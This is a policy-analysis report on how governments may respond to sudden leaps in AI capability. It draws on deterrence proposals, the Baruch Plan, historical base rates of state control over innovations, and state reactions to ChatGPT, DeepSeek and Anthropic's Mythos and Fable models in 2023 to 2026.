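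The example assumes that an attack would work, and most objections to MAIM concern that assumption. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each could hide, disperse and harden its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would be pointless. Cyberattacks are cheaper, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI projects might become very good at resisting them. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable.

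A rival also has to know when to attack. *Refining MAIM*, by the research institute MIRI, says MAIM needs a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find such progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. American companies found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, and officials and companies kept them out of public view for months, which supports this objection. With poor information, a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Mazarr adds that the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to do so.

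*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, stresses that rivals would have much to fear, since a state with superhuman scientists might invent weapons that cancel its opponents' nuclear deterrent. This is a good answer to the objection that rivals would not want to attack, but it does less to show that they could find the right target in time.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the pressure could lead to war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that states would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. Forecasters might therefore do best to watch the leading state, which would have both the stronger weapons and a temporary advantage to protect.

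Forecasters should therefore assess each method of sabotage separately. Spying on a leading developer is close to certain. Covert interference is plausible but hard to confirm, since a failed training run looks much the same whatever caused it. A missile strike by one nuclear power on another's data centres would have almost no precedent.

### The Baruch Plan

Bargaining also has a famous early case. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work, and states would give up the right to do such work themselves. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working.

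Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Americans feared giving up their weapons with no way to detect cheating. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own programme while the United States still had bombs and would always know how to make them. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

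*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues emphasize that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he had good reason to expect one within a few years, so a more generous offer might also have failed.

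The great powers did make nuclear agreements later, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. This suggests that a serious agreement is least likely just after a leap gives one state a long lead. If a rival can catch up within months, the leader has less to give up and more reason to negotiate. But Hatz also reports Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that the shock of the bomb made radical proposals respectable for a few years. A forecaster could reasonably expect ambitious offers soon after a leap in AI and binding limits much later, if at all.

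### China and the middle powers

China's published plans look more like preparation for a long competition than for a sudden showdown. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Mazarr, apparently writing in early 2026, says that according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They also see free, open models as a way to win influence abroad. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Chinese leadership may have become more worried since, but outsiders can't read its private assessments, which would matter most here.

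Chinese companies also copy through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

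Unlike stealing a bomb design, distillation takes just an account with the developer, but it works only on models that companies sell. If Washington restricted access to a new system after a leap, Chinese developers would lose this way of catching up, and China would have more reason to spy or to spend heavily on its own research.

So far the United States and China have bargained over much smaller things than Baruch did. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai, but neither the agreement nor the proposal limits what a developer may build.

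Most other states can neither match the leaders nor threaten them, so they choose between buying access to the leaders' AI and building weaker systems of their own. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to host a large campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. South Korea picked five teams in August 2025 to develop national models. The American order of June 2026 showed the risk of relying on access, because it also applied to citizens of allied countries.

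In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but they conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. They warn that the EU may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and falling behind economically and strategically. Above all, they recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on how to prepare.

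## Which past cases count, and what rates they give

A forecaster can avoid cherry-picking past cases by scoring every entry on a list of technologies that someone compiled for another purpose. Two published studies do this for advanced AI. Both concern the US government, and both use lists that the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways put together, so agreement between them would prove little.

### The Pivotal study

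*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, the study from the Pivotal fellowship, covers 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023 (one entry apparently counts as half). It scores each one on whether the US government could make at least half of the important decisions just before the technology first worked. The car and the laser scored 0, and the first synthetic virus, a poliovirus made in 2002, scored 1. The electronic computer scored 0.33 because several groups developed it under different arrangements. The scores total 7.7, which gives the base rate of 28%.

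The author then split the list by period and by cost. Government control was more common during the world wars and the Cold War (5.37 of 15.5 innovations, or 35%) than in other years (2.33 of 12, or 19%). It was also more common among costly projects (3 of 8, or 38%) than among cheaper ones (4.7 of 19.5, or 24%). A project counted as costly if the share of GDP it cost would exceed a billion dollars today. For illustration, the author estimated a 30% chance of government control if the next ten years bring a cold war with China, and 20% if they are peaceful.

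Neither gap is reliable. If the scorer had judged one of the three costly government projects to be private, the rate for costly projects would fall to 25%, almost the same as for cheap ones. The wartime gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 27 innovations on the list, 15 are from wartime and about seven are government cases. If those seven were spread at random across the list, five or more would fall in the wartime group about 30% of the time. The wartime cases also all come from the middle of the twentieth century, so anything else distinctive about those decades could explain the difference.

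The author found no clear decline in government control over time, apart from a peak around 1945. This bears on the common claim that today's government could no longer run a Manhattan Project. But with so few cases, even a real decline would be hard to see.

### Thirty-five American innovations

Anderson-Samways and Delaney scored 35 innovations in five overlapping classes for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, using the strict definition of a government-led project from their forecast question.

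| Class | What it contains | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions that spread through the whole economy | 40% |
| Ambitious science projects | Difficult technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
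| Past AI systems | Widely cited American models that the research group Epoch AI considers historically significant | 23% |

AI arguably belongs in all five classes, but their rates range from 23% to 78%. The classes are also small. Seven projects out of nine would give the rate for megaprojects, and four cases out of seven would give the rate for dual-use technologies.

Three of these classes also appear in the Pivotal study, where the overall rate was only 28%. Much of the difference is probably because the Pivotal list includes inventions from other countries, such as the car, which the US government could hardly have controlled. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out anything that Americans did not develop on their own, including the steam engine, antibiotics and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If ten of the 27.5 innovations on the Pivotal list were foreign and scored zero, removing them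 would raise its rate from 28% to 44%. The smaller list is right for a forecast that assumes an American developer succeeds, and the larger one suits a forecast about whoever succeeds first in any country.

The two studies also differ on how the government works when it is in charge. According to the Pivotal study, contractors finished only 22% of the government-controlled innovations, and government employees finished the rest. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms. Both findings can be true if the studies classify the same project differently, as they do with the Manhattan Project. The Pivotal study counts its scientists as government employees, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney count the project as a consortium of several laboratories.

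Anderson-Samways and Delaney combined the classes in an online tool that estimates how much each feature changes the chance of government leadership, then predicts that chance for a technology like AIR-10. Users choose how relevant each class is. Weighting all five equally gives a 59% chance, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Simply averaging the five shares would give 52%. The tool's interval is so wide that it rules out little except near certainty either way.

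### What eleven people made of the data

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants for their three-hour online workshop and invited 26, of whom 11 attended. The five policy experts among them had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory, an intelligence research agency and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. IDEA does not require them to agree at the end. The participants first practised giving probability ranges and then made their own forecasts. Next they saw each other's forecasts under pseudonyms, along with the historical data. After a discussion they made their final forecasts, which the organizers averaged.

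The average chance that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, if an American developer built one by the end of 2035, was 34%. The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%. Participants also gave a range in which they were 90% confident that a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster's answer would fall, and these ranges averaged 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% among five ways it could happen:

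- The government coordinates two or more laboratories in a consortium (14%).
- One private company builds the system under a voluntary contract (9%).
- A single government laboratory does all the work (4%).
- The government nationalizes a company's project midway (4%).
- The government legally compels a company to build the system (3%).

The consortium may have come first partly because, as two participants pointed out, its definition was so broad that it included any combination of laboratories, public or private. Four participants also thought the government would not want to pick one winner among the companies.

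Eight of the eleven participants said the historical data had made them raise their overall forecast, and those who named a reference class mentioned megaprojects most often. But Anderson-Samways and Delaney concluded that the workshop had changed little. Participants' first forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones (an R² of 0.9), and their ranges were as wide at the end as at the start. The R² shows that participants who were more sceptical than the rest of the group stayed that way, but it would be just as high if everyone had added ten points, so it doesn't by itself show that forecasts changed little. However, Anderson-Samways and Delaney also report that the changes were fairly small on average.

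The group therefore ended 25 points below the 59% from the historical data. They had reasons to discount that figure, such as the government's preference for private development and its lack of in-house expertise. Their estimate was also below the historical figure on whether the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project. The past cases suggested 77%, and the participants, who saw no historical data for this question, said 46%.

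At the time, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website where no money is bet, put the chance of a government project developing the first "transformative AI" much lower, at 13%. The forecast on that question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), has also stood at 15%, with 76% for a for-profit company. Part of the gap between the Metaculus and workshop forecasts may come from the wording, because Metaculus users could reasonably count a company working under a government contract as for-profit, whereas the workshop could count it as government-led. The workshop gave only 8% to the two outcomes in which a single government laboratory finishes the work.

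Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) comes closer to how a state would react. On that question, 82 forecasters put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20%. The question covers any company or project, including one that never builds the first AIR-10, so the 20% is compatible with the workshop's lower figure of 4% for nationalization.

### No nationalizations in 35 cases

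None of the 35 innovations began in a private laboratory and finished in a government one, which a workshop participant cited as a reason to think nationalization unlikely. Laplace's rule, which assumes two possible outcomes, gives an estimate of (0 + 1)/(35 + 2), or about 2.7%. With the workshop's six outcomes (five kinds of government project, plus private development), adding one imaginary case of each would give 1/41, or 2.4%.

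An upper limit is more informative here. If nationalization had a true rate of p and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing none in 35 would be (1 − p)³⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 8.2%. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, gives 8.6%. So the record is compatible with any rate from zero to about 9%, and the participants' 4% is well within that range.

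But the government had led many of the 35 projects from the beginning, so they had no private laboratory to take over. AI development today is mostly private, so the private projects are the relevant cases. If 20 of the 35 were private, which is only a guess, the record would be no takeovers in 20 cases. Laplace's rule would then give a rate of 4.5%, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 15%. The same war or the same officials shaped several of the cases, so they are not independent, which raises the upper limit further.

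### Disputed scores and missing cases

Critics of the Pivotal study questioned two of its zero scores. The author scored the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, but American aircraft makers later built mostly for the military in the Second World War. The human genome also scored zero, although the US government had launched the project to decode it and paid for much of the work. Changing both scores to 1 would raise the base rate from 28% to 35%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney avoided the second problem by excluding the Human Genome Project because it was international.

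A government may ignore one stage of an invention and dominate the next, which makes the aeroplane hard to classify. One critic remarked that if the aeroplane counts as private because of the Wright brothers, AI should already count as private too, because university researchers invented neural networks with little government help. Even that is debatable, as the US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. The Pivotal author replied that nobody knows which stage will be crucial for AI, so a list that mixes stages is a decent approximation. This is partly fair, but mixing stages also makes it hard to say what the 28% rate measures.

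The lists also contain only technologies that became famous. Leaving out failures makes sense for a forecast that assumes someone builds AIR-10, but it makes less sense for predicting reactions, because a government can respond to a technology that never works, or to an exaggerated report of one. The record covers only one country, so it gives no direct evidence on how often the Chinese or French state leads such projects, or on how states without an AI industry behave.

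### Who built it and what the state did next

The biggest limitation of both studies is that they count who built a technology, not how the state reacted after a private company built it. Three of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an AI system after it was completed, which the study's definition would not count. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge this gap and suggest studying such cases in future.

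The laser scored zero because Theodore Maiman built the first one, in 1960, at the private Hughes Research Laboratories. But a year earlier the Pentagon's research agency had given a rival company about a million dollars to pursue the same idea. The agency classified the project, and the idea's inventor, Gordon Gould, could not get a security clearance to work on it. A count of state reactions would include this funding and secrecy, which the score leaves out.

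How the aeroplane is classified also depends on what is being studied. It is an example of both private invention and very late safety regulation, since Congress did not pass the Air Commerce Act until 1926, more than 22 years after the Wrights' first flight.

Estimating rates of state reactions therefore requires a different list, with a trigger and a response for each case. The twenty cases below are a rough start. A response counts if it is a new law, order, seizure, funding condition or large state programme, and the delay runs from the trigger to the first major response. "Harm" means the trigger had already killed people or driven them from their homes.

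| Setting | Trigger | First major binding act | Delay | Kind | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | US enters First World War, April 1917 | Navy takes over commercial radio stations | Days | Takeover | Returned in 1920 |
| War | The same | Wilson takes over railroads, December 1917 | Almost 9 months | Takeover | Returned in 1920 |
| War | Threat of a telegraph strike, US, 1918 | Government takes over telephones and telegraphs, July 1918 | Weeks | Takeover | Returned in 1919 |
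| War | Threat of a steel strike, US, April 1952 | Truman seizes steel mills | None | Takeover | Court ended it after 8 weeks |
| War | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | US Army takes charge of bomb project, August 1942 | 3 years 8 months | State programme | No |
| War | The same | Britain approves bomb project, August 1941 | 2 years 8 months | State programme | Joined American project in 1943 |
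| War | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Stalin creates special committee | 2 weeks | State programme | No |
| Peace | Transistor, US, December 1947 | AT&T consent decree, January 1956 | 8 years | Control without ownership | Replaced in the 1980s |
| Peace | Sputnik, October 1957 | US creates ARPA, February 1958 | 4 months | State programme | No |
| Peace | Berg's letter on recombinant DNA, US, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months | Rules | Loosened from 1979 |
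| Peace | Public-key cryptography, US, November 1976 | Secrecy orders on cipher inventions, April 1978 | 17 months | Secrecy | Withdrawn within 6 months |
| Peace | First IVF birth, July 1978 | No new act in US | – | None | – |
| Peace | Dolly the sheep, February 1997 | US bans federal funding of human cloning | 9 days | Rules | No |
| Peace | Facebook opens to the public, US, September 2006 | No general law on content | – | None | – |
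| Peace | Bird flu experiments, September 2011 | Netherlands requires export licence, April 2012 | 7 months | Secrecy | Licence granted |
| Peace | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | China's national AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months | State programme | No |
| Peace, harm | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | US Patriot Act | 45 days | Rules | Some powers expired |
| Peace, harm | Fukushima, March 2011 | Germany shuts oldest reactors | Under a week | Rules | No |
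| Peace, harm | The same | No new act in Britain | – | None | – |
| Peace, harm | WHO declares COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Most states close schools and restrict travel, March 2020 | 6 weeks | Rules | Nearly all ended |

The cases stop before 2023, so a forecaster can still use the reactions to recent AI systems as a test.

### How the rates change

| Kind of response | All 20 cases | 13 in peacetime | 4 in peacetime with harm | 9 in peacetime without harm |
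|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| State programme | 25% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| Control without ownership | 5% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Secrecy | 10% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| Rules | 25% | 38% | 75% | 22% |
| None | 15% | 23% | 25% | 22% |

These percentages are only illustrative. The cases are ones that people cite to support one view or another, so they are far from a random sample, and in the smallest group a single case changes the rate by 25 percentage points. But how the rates change is still useful.

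All the takeovers in these cases happened in wartime, so a forecaster who expects nationalization in peacetime has to rely on something else, perhaps the bank and oil nationalizations or the claim that rivalry with China will feel like war to American officials. "Peacetime" here includes the Cold War, which the Pivotal study grouped with the wars. Using that grouping would move five cases (the transistor, Sputnik, recombinant DNA, public-key cryptography and IVF) out of peacetime and leave eight. All the takeovers would still be in the war group, but their share of it would fall from 4 in 7 to 4 in 12.

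If we count only peacetime cases with visible harm, rules look like the normal response. In cases without visible harm, state programmes, secrecy, rules and inaction are equally common. A sudden leap in AI capability with no accident belongs with these cases, so their tally is almost no help in predicting which kind of response to expect.

The cases are slightly more informative about speed. If cases in which governments did not act are counted as having the longest delays, the median peacetime delay was about six weeks with visible harm and 17 months without it. Within 180 days, governments had acted in three of the four cases with harm and two of the nine without.

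Even this contrast depends on who compiles the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that many industries got strict oversight only after a serious incident. It cites a 1937 medicine that killed more than 100 Americans, the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and a 1956 airliner collision over the Grand Canyon. The main American laws that followed took about eight months, ten months and a little over two years, respectively. Adding these three cases raises the share of harmful events that led to rules from 75% to 86%, but raises the median delay from six weeks to eight months. All three are well known because a law followed, so they can't show how often disasters lead to no new rules.

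Other choices matter just as much:

- COVID-19 takes up one row because governments copied each other. Giving each of the 180 states its own row would turn the tally into a study of the pandemic.
- Britain banned the implanting of cloned human embryos 19 days after a court found a gap in its law, but almost five years after Dolly. Either event could be the trigger.
- American officials grounded civil aircraft on the morning of 11 September 2001. A scorer who counted that as the first binding act would record no delay at all.
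- Congress did pass a narrow law in 2018 that made websites liable for some sex-trafficking content. Counting it would change social media from "none" to a delay of more than eleven years.

The reversals follow a clearer pattern than the delays. All four takeovers ended within three years, while four of the five state programmes continued. A possible explanation is that owners can sue or lobby to get their property back, while programmes gain defenders, as Higgs argued. But these cases are weak evidence for that explanation, because three of the takeovers came from the same war and Congress had meant them to be temporary.

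### Features that make a case comparable

A forecaster can also start from the features that made governments behave differently and look for cases that share those features with AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differ from one another. These cases can't provide a base rate, but comparing them helps identify relevant features.

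Four of the features are whether the technology is dangerous, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether it is expensive to develop, and whether it depends on physical things a government can control. Nuclear technology has all four. The internet had civilian and military uses and ran on equipment governments could control, but it became cheaper to enter and posed no obvious danger at first. Security agencies considered encryption dangerous, and it had both kinds of use, but anyone could develop it and it needed no special materials. Genetic engineering was potentially dangerous and involved physical samples, but it was cheap.

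Vermeer does not count genetic engineering as a military technology, because the comparison concerns policies at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Others might well disagree, since the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to apply the new biology to weapons in the same years.

The four features need different weights, and danger probably deserves the most. Suppose a forecaster scores frontier AI as having all four, because it needs enormous numbers of chips that a government can track. Nuclear technology then matches it on four features, the internet in its early, expensive years on three, and encryption and genetic engineering on two each. With equal weights, the internet is a better guide to AI than encryption, which seems wrong if officials have just learned that a new model can break into power stations.

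For Vermeer, the best historical model depends first on how dangerous AI turns out to be. If it poses little risk, the internet is the closest model. If it is dangerous, expensive and tied to controllable equipment, nuclear technology is closer. If it is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering is a better model than encryption, where American export controls backfired. The right reference class can therefore change with the leap itself. A leap that comes from a giant new data centre keeps AI close to the nuclear cases, while one that comes from a method anyone can run on ordinary computers moves it closer to genetic engineering and encryption.

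Vermeer asked which kind of governance would work, but governments don't always choose it. A state facing a cheap and dangerous technology might well try export controls first, as the United States did with encryption.

Chatham House, a British think tank, compared the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and identified four conditions that decide whether a crisis changes how countries govern a problem. Leaders have to present the event as a crisis, somebody needs the authority to act, there must be an existing way to turn decisions into action, and the main players need compatible incentives if the change is to last. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but very little international governance followed because no international body was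 responsible for handling such attacks.

But a government that already has the power to act may still be slow to use it. The American government could already issue secrecy orders when researchers published public-key cryptography, yet it took 17 months to impose one on a cipher.

Neither list includes whether a private company in the state's own territory gets there first, the feature that matters most for a leap at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. Among the nine peacetime cases without visible harm, such a company got there first only with the transistor and social media. The state took eight years to settle with AT&T and never passed a general law on social media content. Two cases are too few for a rate. Laplace's rule would put the chance of a takeover at 25%, although neither case ended in one, because the rule adds two imaginary cases, one of them a takeover, to the two real ones.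 To get a more stable number, the forecaster has to include wars, foreign inventions or university research, and then judge how much each of them resembles an AI company in peacetime.

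## What states did after the AI leaps of 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have paid most attention to three leaps in AI: OpenAI's ChatGPT (released on 30 November 2022), the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) and Anthropic's Mythos (April 2026). None came with a disaster, so the best comparison is with the nine earlier peacetime cases without visible harm, where the median delay was 17 months.

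### ChatGPT

Italy was the first state to act. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT throughout Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority needed no new law because EU data protection rules already applied.

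OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies soon began building their own versions. Chinese regulators published draft rules in April 2023 and final "interim measures" on 13 July, about seven and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Companies serving the public must keep their systems' answers in line with "core socialist values", and a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The final rules were milder than the draft and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

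The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Member states began drafting provisions on general-purpose models in 2022, and ChatGPT made those provisions one of the main points of dispute in the negotiations. The law took effect on 1 August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

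Eleven months after ChatGPT's release, US President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Of these four governments, only Italy acted within 180 days. All four eventually made binding rules, a much higher rate than in the historical cases, but people remember these four because they acted. Britain, by contrast, published a plan in March 2023 that left AI to its existing regulators and put off any new law.

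### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It nearly matched the best American reasoning model at a much lower price, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

Several governments restricted the DeepSeek app within weeks. The Italian data authority took ten days to order the company to stop processing Italians' data, compared with 120 days for ChatGPT. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices within about two weeks. South Korea suspended new downloads on 15 February and let them resume on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. These authorities already had the powers they used, and a Chinese app had few local defenders. They were also responding more to where the data went than to what the model could do.

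On 9 April 2025, 79 days after R1's release, the US Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Officials had been considering the step before DeepSeek became famous, so R1 was only part of the reason. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

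### Two months of meetings and voluntary agreements

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, but the company's main concern was hacking. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026), so that they could repair their software first.

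That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to know about the danger from the new model and protect their systems. They could react quickly because Anthropic had already discussed the model with US officials.

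Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If so, the government had some control over the release within days, without issuing any rule. But Anthropic had already announced the restriction as its own decision, and Hassett may have been claiming credit for it.

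The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks on 10 April. The following week, Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, restated Collingridge's dilemma there, saying that rules made too early could miss their target or distort the technology, but "if you go too late things can get out of control".

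Some European regulators had not been able to test the model. They were still trying to learn what it could do while American officials were deciding how seriously to take it.

Britain's financial authorities, the National Cyber Security Centre and a range of firms discussed Mythos on 22 April, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that they concluded the industry was "prepared". But on 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury jointly warned that frontier models were already better at hacking than a skilled person, and much faster and cheaper, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

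Yet at the end of May, the regulators were still not planning to regulate AI in finance, and they gave the speed of the technology as a reason. *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they told firms to strengthen their security instead. McConnell and 't Hart would call this calculated inaction, because the regulators had noticed the danger and chosen not to write rules.

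On 5 May, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and the new agreements built on earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Mythos probably made the new agreements more urgent, but the programme did not begin because of it.

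President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It required the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". It also required officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. Under another clause, nothing in that part of the order authorizes compulsory licences for new models. The White House later kept the framework's final terms secret.

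Industry had helped to soften the order. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order was otherwise nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

The order did bind federal agencies. For example, it gave the government's cybersecurity agency 30 days to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian government systems. But as of 11 June, nine weeks after Mythos was announced, the American response included no binding measure on any developer.

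### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

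*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes David Sacks's account of the government's side. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable. When Anthropic refused, the government reluctantly used export controls to stop what Sacks described as a usable cyber weapon.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. The letter, which it received at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, did not explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic says it had been given only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable did not keep this ability from anyone. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human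 experts, so officials had some reason to worry that a more serious bypass would follow.

People have suggested other triggers. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and that the order was part of the administration's wider quarrel with Anthropic. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

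A forecaster would count the order differently depending on which account is true. If the bypass caused it, the order is an example of a frightening near miss leading to emergency action. If it was mainly punishment for the company's dispute with the Department of War, it is weak evidence of how the government reacts to new capabilities. Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. Both facts partly support the second explanation, though the Amazon report explains the timing better.

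The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, unless they were lawful permanent residents of the United States. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Even checking each user's passport would not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that such software might automatically pass on a request from a foreign employee. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, also lost access.

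### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send these letters without public notice or comment, and had already used them to restrict chip sales to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

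After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its legal basis. The department had cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to people from every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

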